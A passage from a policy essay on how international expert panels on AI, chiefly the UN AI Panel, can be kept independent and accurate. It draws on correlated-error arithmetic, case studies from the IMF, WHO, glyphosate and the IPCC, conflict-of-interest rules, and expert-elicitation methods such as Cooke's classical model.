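The digital office raises the panel's money, which gives its staff a reason to avoid trouble with donors. Fundraising would be awkward if the panel were about to criticise a donor government. Donors can also influence the work by choosing which activities to fund. If a donor offered to pay for another meeting like the one in Madrid, but on a single topic, the panel might well write more about that topic. Tucker and colleagues therefore want pooled funding. They also want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, because the digital office has its own policy mandate.

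No public evidence shows that the secretariat has changed a finding, but one passage in the July report might make outsiders wonder. The panel described the existing forums for discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists as inadequate, and called a platform based at the UN "one promising option to host this dialogue". That may well be right, since no other organisation includes nearly every country. But UN staff would also be expected to favour a UN platform, and readers can't tell whether a panel member or a UN official first wrote the passage.

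## What happens when one institution's experts share an error

Expert advice can go wrong even when nobody has tried to influence it. Experts who have the same training, data or assumptions can make the same mistake, which is called a correlated error. Consulting more experts like them does little to reduce the error, and their agreement makes it harder to notice.

### How much a shared error costs

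Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as how many months until AI can do a certain job. Each expert's error has variance s², so s is the typical size of the error. Any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the average combines n variances of s² with n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n²:

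[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The average of m independent experts would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, 40 experts are worth only about 3.1 independent ones. Adding experts shrinks the (1 − r)/n part of the variance but not the r part, so a panel with this correlation can never be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent experts.

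Two panels of 20 are more accurate together if they think differently. Suppose the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3 within each panel and 0.1 between members of different panels. Each panel's average has variance s²(0.3 + 0.7/20), or 0.335s², and the two averages have a covariance of 0.1s². The variance of their combined average is (0.335 + 0.1)s²/2, or about 0.22s², so the two panels together are as accurate as about 4.6 independent experts. The last column of the table assumes that each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 months.

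| Experts | Worth in independent experts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, correlation 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.1 months |
| 40, correlation 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 months |
| 400, correlation 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 months |
| Two panels of 20, correlation 0.3 within and 0.1 between | 4.6 | 4.7 months |
| 40, correlation 0.1 | 8.2 | 3.5 months |
| 40, independent | 40 | 1.6 months |

People who meet every week for months tend to adopt one another's assumptions. Keeping the two groups of 20 on separate panels slows this down, although one panel containing both would in principle be just as accurate.

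Separate panels also make a shared error easier to notice. Members of one panel can't detect it by comparing their estimates, because they are all wrong in the same direction. If the disagreement within each panel were a reliable guide, the averages of two panels would differ by about 2.6 months. In this example they would typically differ by about 6.9 months, which should make both panels check their assumptions.

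Nobody has measured these correlations for an AI panel, and 0.3 and 0.1 are only illustrative. The real correlations probably vary a lot by question. Experts who all rely on test results from the same few developers could have highly correlated errors about what frontier models can do, even if they come from 33 countries.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn governments of danger, but it gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis that began in 2007. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which examined the years 2004 to 2007, found that the IMF had largely endorsed American and British financial practices. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF had started an exercise to identify vulnerable countries,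 but it left out rich countries even though some board members wanted them included.

The evaluators blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people not to question its basic premises. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who thought that market discipline and self-regulation would keep banks out of serious trouble. The models they most respected included only a rudimentary treatment of money and asset markets. The staff worried about a sudden fall in the dollar and largely ignored evidence of other dangers.

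The evaluators also suspected "intellectual capture". IMF staff felt uncomfortable challenging rich countries' central banks and were sometimes in awe of them. These central banks had many highly qualified economists and better data on their own countries' banks. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described among American bank regulators. Because the IMF had partly adopted its opinion from the central banks, that opinion added little to theirs.

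Some people inside the IMF did see the danger. Its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned in a speech in August 2005 that financial development had made the world riskier. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* also identified some of the risks, but almost half of the staff surveyed in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used it. Several senior staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also saw that colleagues who had agreed with the prevailing view faced no penalty when it proved wrong.

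Governments sometimes pressed the IMF to soften its criticism, but the evaluators didn't think this was a major reason it failed to foresee the crisis. Staff reported no overt pressure from the United States, where the crisis began. Self-censorship may have mattered more. One employee said it was impossible to speak truth to the authorities because "you're owned by these governments".

In their official response, IMF staff (2011) objected that "groupthink" was "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had considered contrary views and misjudged them, and that they had lacked important data, some of which financial supervisors had been reluctant to share. They also pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The few people the evaluators credited with foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from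 American or British universities, much like the IMF's own staff.

The evaluators answered the point about data well, since the IMF estimated the financial sector's losses in April 2008 with no more access to data than before. The point about other experts is harder to answer. If nearly the whole profession shared the error, a second IMF staffed by the same profession would probably have repeated it. But economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned for years about rapid growth in credit and asset prices. They were macroeconomists too, so they may have reached a different conclusion more because of the theories they favoured than because of their backgrounds. Their former chief economist, William White, was later in the group that advised the IMF's evaluators.

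Those warnings changed little, so a second institution doesn't help much unless somebody has to respond to it. The evaluators also wanted the IMF to encourage dissenting views and to give its members a clear, consistent message about risks, and these goals are hard to reconcile. The IMF could do both, but staff who must agree on one message will again have a reason to drop the awkward parts.

### WHO and airborne COVID-19

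WHO made a similar mistake about how COVID-19 spreads. In early 2020 it told people that the virus travelled mainly on contaminated surfaces and in droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre. The virus also travels in aerosols, tiny particles that people breathe in and that can stay in the air for hours. The difference mattered because washing hands and keeping a short distance protect people from droplets, but people need ventilation, filtered air and well-fitting masks to protect themselves from aerosols.

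The dates below come mainly from *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) and *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021).

| Date | What WHO said |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2020 | Its director-general called the virus airborne, then corrected himself and said he had meant droplets |
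| 28 March 2020 | It announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and treated claims to the contrary as misinformation |
| 9 July 2020 | It said studies had not demonstrated spread by aerosols from coughing, speaking, singing or breathing |
| November 2020 | It began to promote ventilation, without explaining why |
| 30 April 2021 | It accepted that aerosols were important but avoided the word "airborne" |
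| 23 December 2021 | It stated on a web page that the virus spreads through the air at both short and long range |

WHO took almost 21 months to go from the March tweet to the December web page. It issued its July 2020 statement in reply to an open letter published three days earlier. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage, 239 scientists in 32 countries signed the letter. They asked WHO to revise its recommendations, but WHO found their evidence unconvincing.

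WHO relied largely on an expert group of hospital doctors trained in infectious diseases. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, members were strongly committed to evidence-based medicine and reluctant to consider evidence other than randomised trials. Such trials work well for testing drugs but poorly for finding out how particles move through a room. Physicists and engineers who study aerosols had relevant evidence, but no aerosol scientists co-wrote WHO's guideline or the evidence review WHO commissioned.

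The group's reasoning also contained an error that an aerosol scientist would probably have noticed. WHO treated the fact that most people caught the virus at close range as evidence that it spread by droplets. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so close-range infection is consistent with both theories. Textbooks had long put the line between droplets that fall and aerosols that float at five microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but much larger particles can float too.

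Jimenez and colleagues trace the error to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that infection through the air was very unlikely. He was trying to discredit the old belief that disease came from bad air, and he went too far. Doctors then treated airborne infection as unimportant for all the major respiratory diseases until 1962, when researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis spread that way. The specialists who advised WHO had inherited Chapin's exaggerated doubt about airborne infection.

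Most of these critics were parties to the dispute, so their account of their opponents needs some caution. Other explanations for WHO's delay are that high-grade masks were scarce, better ventilation was expensive, and officials feared panic. The epidemiologist May Chu, quoted in a university's summary of Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), said that WHO tends to be conservative to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. The mask shortage can't fully explain the delay, because people can also reduce airborne spread by opening windows.

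The critics have better support from Heather Hallett, the judge who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and took no part in the scientific dispute. In *We coped, but only just* (2026), she concludes that Britain's early infection-control guidance was flawed because it failed to consider how much the virus spread through aerosols. She recommends that a future guidance body include experts in viral transmission as well as clinicians, and that it allow for every plausible route of spread until evidence rules that route out.

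Health authorities in Britain, the United States and parts of Canada made the same mistake as WHO. They had similar specialists and often followed WHO's advice, so their agreement was weak evidence that WHO was right. Japan reached a different view early. Its health workers looked for people whom patients might have infected, but they also traced patients' past movements to find where they had been infected. By 9 March 2020 the government had analysed several clusters, and it soon told people to avoid closed, crowded places and close conversation. Tracing infections backwards gave Japan information that another committee of similar doctors might have missed.

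In November 2021, WHO convened a broader group in which engineers and aerosol scientists joined the doctors. One of its two chairs, Yuguo Li, had studied how air carries infection and co-wrote the historical account with Jimenez and colleagues. In WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), the group rejected any single size limit between droplets and aerosols and adopted "through the air" as a general term for two routes. In "airborne transmission", people inhale infectious particles at short or long range, and in "direct deposition", particles land on the mouth, nose or eyes. AFP's *WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens* (2024) reported the result on 18 April 2024.

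Four public health agencies, from Africa, China, Europe and the United States, agreed to the new terms. WHO acknowledged that the experts had not agreed on everything and wanted more research before changing its guidance on infection control. Bringing in the missing disciplines corrected the vocabulary but also made a full consensus harder to reach.

### Why consensus makes findings cautious

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied how scientists had assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the threat of sea level rise from melting ice in West Antarctica. They found that assessments tended to understate dangers, partly because scientists felt they had to present a united view. Three of them later gave an example. Suppose most experts think a number lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to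 10, so the report gives that range and readers never learn about the 100.

Something close to this happened in the IPCC's 2007 climate assessment, which projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, depending on emissions. The IPCC left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea because it didn't think the research could support a figure. It mentioned this in the report, but many readers remembered only the range. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and projected 26 to 82 centimetres, though it also used different emissions scenarios.

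Requiring unanimity can make a statement much weaker, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 40 experts each estimate the chance of some harm, and their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They will all sign a statement that "the chance is at least X" only if X is no higher than the lowest estimate, which will be about 8%. With ten experts, the lowest estimate would be about 15%.

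A panel of people who think differently has a more accurate average but a weaker consensus. The same 40 experts who agree that the chance is at least 8% could also agree that it is at most about 52%. Consensus by itself makes the finding vaguer, and the report becomes reassuring only if it includes the 8% and leaves out the 52%. Scientists have a professional reason to report only the lower figure, because they usually expect whoever claims an effect to prove it.

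Caution about what to claim is different from caution about what might cause harm. WHO was cautious about claiming airborne spread, so it gave less protective advice. Under the precaution Hallett recommends, a panel could say that it has not established a route of infection but that hospitals should guard against it anyway. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2025 paper, similarly argues for acting before the evidence is complete.

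The IMF's evaluators wanted it to emphasise risks more often, but its staff worried that routine warnings would raise false alarms and make governments stop listening. Suppose missing a crisis does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that a warning would prevent the damage. If p is the chance of a crisis, a warning is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A panel that waits until every member is convinced will warn far too late. But about 19 out of 20 warnings issued at that threshold would be false, so the staff's worry was reasonable too. Giving the probability with the warning would help, because a government told that the chance is 5% has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

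Maria Ressa described the same pull towards caution when she called the UN AI Panel's July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In the same speech, recorded by UN Transcripts, she said members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, which she took as a sign that science gives people a common language. But people from different countries and disciplines can still share assumptions, for example if they rely on the same studies, so their agreement alone doesn't show that a finding is right.

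### Did the UN panel overemphasise catastrophe?

Some critics thought the report had the opposite fault. Tucker and colleagues complained that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems much more thinly. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they didn't doubt those members' integrity. They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the panel's membership.

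This is compatible with Ressa's remark, because the need for consensus affects how strongly a panel words each finding, while its members' interests affect which subjects get the most pages. A report could therefore understate every risk it covers and still give one kind of risk too much space.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, more specifically accused the panel of leaving people out of its definition of AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had defined AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning human designers or anyone's objectives. Salvaggio thought this reflected the outlook of the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI systems may act in ways their makers don't expect.

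The evidence for Bengio's influence is weak. Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, well before the panel existed. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. But a definition can spread an assumption effectively, because other bodies copy it and few readers argue with it.

Bengio's position raises a broader and more serious worry, because he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel drew on, and sits on the EU Scientific Panel. He is one of the most cited scientists in the field, and it would be odd for all three to do without him. Still, a minister who finds the same warning in two reports may treat the second as confirmation of the first. If two panels of 20 share leaders and sources, and the correlation between them rises from 0.1 to 0.25, together they are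 equivalent to 3.4 independent experts instead of 4.6, barely more than a single panel of 40.

### Glyphosate and the problem of two answers

Expert bodies have disagreed, for example, over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on pesticides, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

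The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. The food regulator had to advise on whether the EU should keep glyphosate on the market, so it also worked out how much exposure would be safe. The cancer agency considered both pure glyphosate and the commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while the regulator concentrated on glyphosate itself.

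They also disagreed about the science. The cancer agency used only publicly available evidence, while the regulator also relied on unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same mouse tumours differently. Almost a hundred scientists then wrote to the European Commission to criticise the regulator's reasoning, and the regulator published a detailed reply.

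Each body's critics also accused it of being too close to an interested party. Glyphosate's main producer, Monsanto, had secretly helped write favourable scientific papers, and a specialist who advised the cancer agency's group later worked for law firms suing the company. Most other regulators agreed with the European one, but they had drawn on many of the same company studies, so treating their conclusions as independent would exaggerate the support for its view.

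A second panel, run jointly by WHO and the UN's food agency, concluded in 2016 that glyphosate in people's diets was unlikely to cause cancer. WHO seemed to have contradicted itself, although both statements can be true. California added glyphosate to its list of cancer-causing chemicals in 2017 because of the cancer agency's decision. The EU followed its own regulators and renewed glyphosate's approval that year, then renewed it again in 2023 for ten years.

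A single authoritative body would have had to choose one set of studies and one interpretation of the tumours, and outsiders might never have learned how much depended on those choices. The case for a single body is that having two confused the public, and each side of a lawsuit easily found an eminent institution to quote. The public would have been less confused if both bodies had stated prominently what question they were answering.

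### One AI panel or several

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two separate assessments before the UN panel existed. The paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI governance initiative. It argued that no single process could be inclusive, fast, rigorous and up to date at once. Involving many governments slows the work, and requiring peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

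Under this plan, the UN would run a broad assessment over several years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. Governments would help to write it, as they do at the IPCC, so that they would accept its findings. A separate body would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control that report, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The paper considered three hosts for it:

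- The network of national AI safety institutes had the closest contact with the technology, but it included few countries.
- The OECD had long experience of annual technical reports, but many governments see it as a club of rich nations.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, had fewer geopolitical ties but uncertain funding.

The UN chose an annual report led by scientists instead, so there are now two such reports, and Bengio leads or co-leads both. Their scopes differ, since the safety report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the treatment of risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. They also noted that the safety report gave its chair full editorial control. The Irish representative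 on the safety report's advisory panel found the tone of its interim edition "excessively negative". The UN panel would have been a more useful check on whether that complaint was fair if it had a different chair.

One of the three main objections to having rival bodies is that they duplicate work. Two panels that read the same thousand papers and summarise them in the same way waste a lot of time. But repeating a judgement is the only way to find out whether another group would reach it, so the panels could share a library of evidence and still draw their conclusions separately. Pouget and colleagues suggested closer coordination than that, with joint events and overlapping advisers, experts or staff. This would save effort but also make the panels' judgements more correlated, which would remove part of the reason for having two.

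Another objection is that there aren't enough experts. The UN panel, the EU panel and the safety report together already involve nearly 200 people. Pouget and colleagues worried that the UN's resources would be spread too thinly if it had to match a specialist body's technical depth. They thought that if only one process were possible, it should probably be a scientific report led by the UN.

The formula gives an estimate of how much weaker a second panel's experts can be before a single panel is better. A single panel of 40 first-rate experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is worth about 3.1 such experts working independently. Replacing 20 of them with a separate panel of 20 weaker experts, whose typical errors are 20% larger, raises that to about 3.8. The single panel is better only if the second group's errors are more than about 40% larger. These figures assume a correlation of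 0.1 between the panels, which would be hard to achieve in a field where most leading scientists know one another.

The strongest objection is that governments will pick whichever answer they like, as the glyphosate dispute shows. A government that opposes regulation could quote the less alarming AI report and ignore the other. But governments can also ignore a single report, and the United States voted against the UN panel before the panel had written anything. Two conflicting reports also help the public challenge a government's choice, because its opponents can quote the report the minister rejected and ask why.

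The case for several bodies is much weaker in an emergency. If an AI model is spreading through hospital computers, officials need one set of instructions, and competing advice could do more harm than a somewhat worse answer. The case for several bodies is strongest for slow questions on which few people can check the experts, such as how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI.

A second body for those questions need not be large. If the UN's 40 members have a correlation of 0.3, adding ten more people like them would raise the panel's equivalent number of independent experts only from 3.1 to 3.2. Adding ten people from outside its usual circles, working separately and with a correlation of 0.1 to the main panel, would raise it to about 4.5, provided governments gave the outsiders' average as much weight as that of the 40 members.

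## Which safeguards work

Separate panels can catch each other's mistakes, but they do this badly if the same company pays members of both. Most expert bodies therefore have rules about their members' jobs, money and time in office. Rules about how experts reach their judgements are less common, though researchers have tested one of them much more thoroughly than the rules about members.

### Declarations of interests

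International expert bodies usually ask members to declare their interests. These declarations mainly guard against influence from companies, though a good form also covers ties to governments and foundations. Tucker and colleagues compared the practices of three bodies. The last row of the table comes from the European Commission's rules for the EU Scientific Panel.

| Body | What happens to the declarations |
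|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can look up each expert's form in a searchable database |
| WHO | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| EU Scientific Panel | They are public, and members must be independent of every AI provider |

A public database lets a journalist or a rival scientist check whether officials have overlooked a conflict. At the IPCC, only a committee reads the declarations, so outsiders have to trust it, much as they had to trust WHO in 2009. But a volunteer may be more willing to list a spouse's shares on a confidential form, and it is unclear which system produces fuller answers. Public declarations also make research possible. Pham-Kanter could compare the votes of American drug advisers with and without ties only because the ties were on record.

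### How the IPCC got its policy

In 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, although its parent agencies did (Lincoln Daily News, 2010). Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, advised green energy companies and sat on their boards. He said he had been cleared of any conflict and had given away the money from these roles. The IPCC had also admitted errors in its 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

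On 10 March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its report of 30 August, the council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC's leaders and for all authors, review editors and staff responsible for the content of reports.

An IPCC task group then worked out the details. According to its background paper, the council wanted to protect the IPCC's credibility without overburdening its volunteers. The council also suggested distinguishing strong views from conflicts of interest. This is fair to scientists, who should be able to hold firm opinions, but it means such a policy gives little protection against a dominant school of thought.

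Governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, 14 months after the request for a review. Their decision (IPCC 2011) let the new conflict-of-interest committee draft its own working methods and required it to submit them to governments within a year. The working group on the physical science had its own form. Curry (2011), a climate scientist and critic of the IPCC, quoted the group's guidance to authors that only its co-chairs would use the information.

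The review shows that outsiders can get a large expert body to change its rules fairly quickly. No one has compared IPCC reports from before and after the policy to see whether it made the advice less biased.

### The coin-jar experiment

People who know that an adviser has a conflict of interest are supposed to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this on 147 Carnegie Mellon University students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full.

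Some students were "estimators", who saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. They earned more for more accurate guesses. Others were "advisers", who examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the advisers who were paid for high guesses, the estimator saw a note in large type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

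Across six jars, the average true value was $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
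| Estimators' pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Estimators who knew about the conflict did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

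Students in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, which complicates the result because inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. The fall in estimators' pay also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when this was not disclosed to the estimator and $255,000 when it was. Estimators allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

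### Later experiments on disclosure

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three such papers. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

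Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who gave a figure outside it was plainly lying, whereas an adviser in the coin-jar experiment could always claim an honest mistake. Cain is defending his own result, but Deck and Tracy (2020) provide some independent support for it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a study of advisers' reputations, they reported more evidence of perverse effects.

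Advice about AI probably resembles the coin jars in this respect. If a panel member with shares in a developer says that the chance of losing control of a model is 1%, nobody will soon be able to show that it was 5%. But the member's colleagues on the panel know the subject and can argue back, which the students, who had ten seconds to look at a jar, could not do.

Disclosure is still better than secrecy. When advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it makes them more likely to do so. Disclosure also allows someone else to intervene. It is dangerous mainly when an authority collects the forms and treats the problem as solved.

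### Exclusion and testimony

The strictest rule is to exclude anyone with a tie to the industry. The European Commission's draft rules for the EU panel barred experts with "financial or other interests" in an AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wanted the rules to state that declaring a conflict would make an applicant ineligible. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) also pointed out an apparent contradiction, because the draft required the panel's chair and secretariat to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when assigning tasks, even though experts with conflicts were supposed to be kept off the panel.

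The final regulation still requires them to do this, which seems right. A member could acquire a conflict after joining, or have a grant from a company, such as a chip maker or a bank, that doesn't count as an AI provider but has a stake in the outcome.

The main objection to strict exclusion is that it leaves too few people who understand frontier AI. The InterAcademy Partnership, which absorbed the council that reviewed the IPCC, argues more generally in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may give them insights a panel needs. It therefore judges each case separately. The academies that nominate candidates check, among other things, whether the candidate or an organisation where they hold a position could profit from the panel's conclusions.

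How much ability a panel loses by excluding experts depends heavily on how many there are to choose from. In the simplified model used earlier for quotas, the best 40 of 2,600 applicants score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If half the applicants had disqualifying ties, and ties were unrelated to ability, the best 40 of the rest would still average about 2.3.

But suppose an authority needs three specialists in protecting model weights from theft, and only 30 people in the world qualify, 24 of whom work for or advise developers. The best three of all 30 would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the typical specialist. If the authority excludes the 24 with ties to developers, the best three of the remaining six would average only 0.7. The loss is larger if companies hire the best specialists.

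People with conflicts of interest can still testify without voting. The European Medicines Agency allows some of them to appear as expert witnesses, who may only provide information and answer questions. WHO's cancer agency has "invited specialists", who join the discussion but take no part in classifying a substance. Similarly, an engineer from Google DeepMind could explain to a panel how developers monitor a training run, but would not help decide whether the monitoring is good enough.

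This answers most of the objection, but a persuasive witness can still strongly influence a report. A panel can reduce the risk by recording the testimony, hearing from a rival company too, and asking witnesses to leave before members deliberate. But witnesses who never see the draft can't point out its mistakes. Sending them the technical passages to check, and publishing their comments, would solve much of this problem.

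### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal means that a member stays on the panel but steps aside from questions in which they have an interest. The panel loses little if the interest affects few questions. A member who works for a hospital could sit out a discussion of medical AI and help with everything else. But an employee of a frontier developer would have to sit out most of a report on frontier AI, and so could contribute little to it.

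On a panel that writes by consensus, recusal also has to cover drafting and comments. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to have recusal rules and a standing committee to apply them.

A waiting period stops officials from joining a company they oversaw until some time after they leave. It is meant to reduce the influence of hoping for a future job, which declarations mostly miss because there is nothing yet to declare. The patent-office study gives a reason to worry about such hopes, but it didn't test a waiting period. The rule could also deter many talented people from becoming officials. Someone offered $1 million a year would lose most of that sum by waiting a year on an official's salary, and all of it if the authority paid nothing.

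This suggests paid waiting periods for inspectors and senior staff who can fine a company or delay a product. An unpaid professor who contributes to an annual report has much less to offer a company and would have good reason to refuse a waiting period.

### Term limits and pooled funding

Term limits are meant to keep one school of thought from dominating and members from growing too comfortable with the secretariat. In 2010 the IPCC's chair could serve two six-year terms. The InterAcademy Council thought this was too long and recommended that the chair and the working groups' co-chairs serve for only one assessment. According to the United Nations, Harold Shapiro, who led the council's review, said the recommendation was meant to bring in a variety of perspectives and was not a judgement on the current leaders.

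*Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing a quarter or half of the UN AI Panel's members every two to four years. Members would serve for about four years if half were replaced every two years, but for about 16 years if a quarter were replaced every four.

The UN appointed all 40 members of the panel at once for three years. If it replaced all of them in 2029, no member would have experience producing the panel's reports. Staggered terms would avoid this, but new members bring new ideas only if selectors look beyond the old members' colleagues and students.

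Pooled funding addresses pressure from donors. Governments and foundations pay into a common fund, so no donor's money pays for a particular report. Dignum and colleagues would go further and give the panel a fixed annual sum from the UN or, failing that, many small contributions from member states. The drawback of pooling is that some donors give more when they can choose what they pay for.

The IPCC coped when the United States cut its funding in 2017, which suggests that shared funding can withstand the loss of one donor, but this is one case. The people running a fund that gets half its money from one country would still have reason to fear upsetting that country.

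### Separate estimates before discussion

Even if all of these rules work perfectly, everyone on a panel could still defer to its most famous member. A simple remedy is to have members write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. This is the first step in structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting experts' judgements separately and combining them by a set rule.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first received the same background material and privately estimated every quantity in a model of an AI risk, with written reasons. The organisers looked for large disagreements and brought the experts together to discuss them. Experts could then revise their estimates but did not have to agree. Under the protocol, experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values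 before their best guess, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

This protects an unusual view for long enough to get a hearing. It does nothing about a mistake that everyone made before arriving.

Expert elicitation is also slow and expensive and typically needs an experienced facilitator, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of an expert workshop. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and experts struggle to give informed figures without incidents or test results to start from.

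### Cooke's method

Most panels give every member's estimate the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to people who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. WHO has drawn on the method to study food-borne disease, and scientists used it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it in detail. In outline, it works like this:

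1. Analysts write test questions from the experts' field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions.
2. For each question, an expert gives three figures. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
3. These figures create four intervals. The analysts count the share of true values, s, that falls into each one. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be close to the expected shares, p, of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
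4. The analysts calculate 2M × Σ s ln(s/p), where M is the number of questions and Σ means adding up over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
5. They also score informativeness, which is Σ p ln(p/r). Here r is the share of the whole plausible range that an interval covers. Experts who give narrow ranges score higher.
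6. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score, divided by the total for all experts. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.
7. The analysts combine the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions about percentages. Expert A gives wide ranges, B gives narrower ones and C gives very narrow ones. To keep the arithmetic short, we calculate each expert's informativeness from the typical answer shown.

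| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95%) | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 48, 50, 52 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
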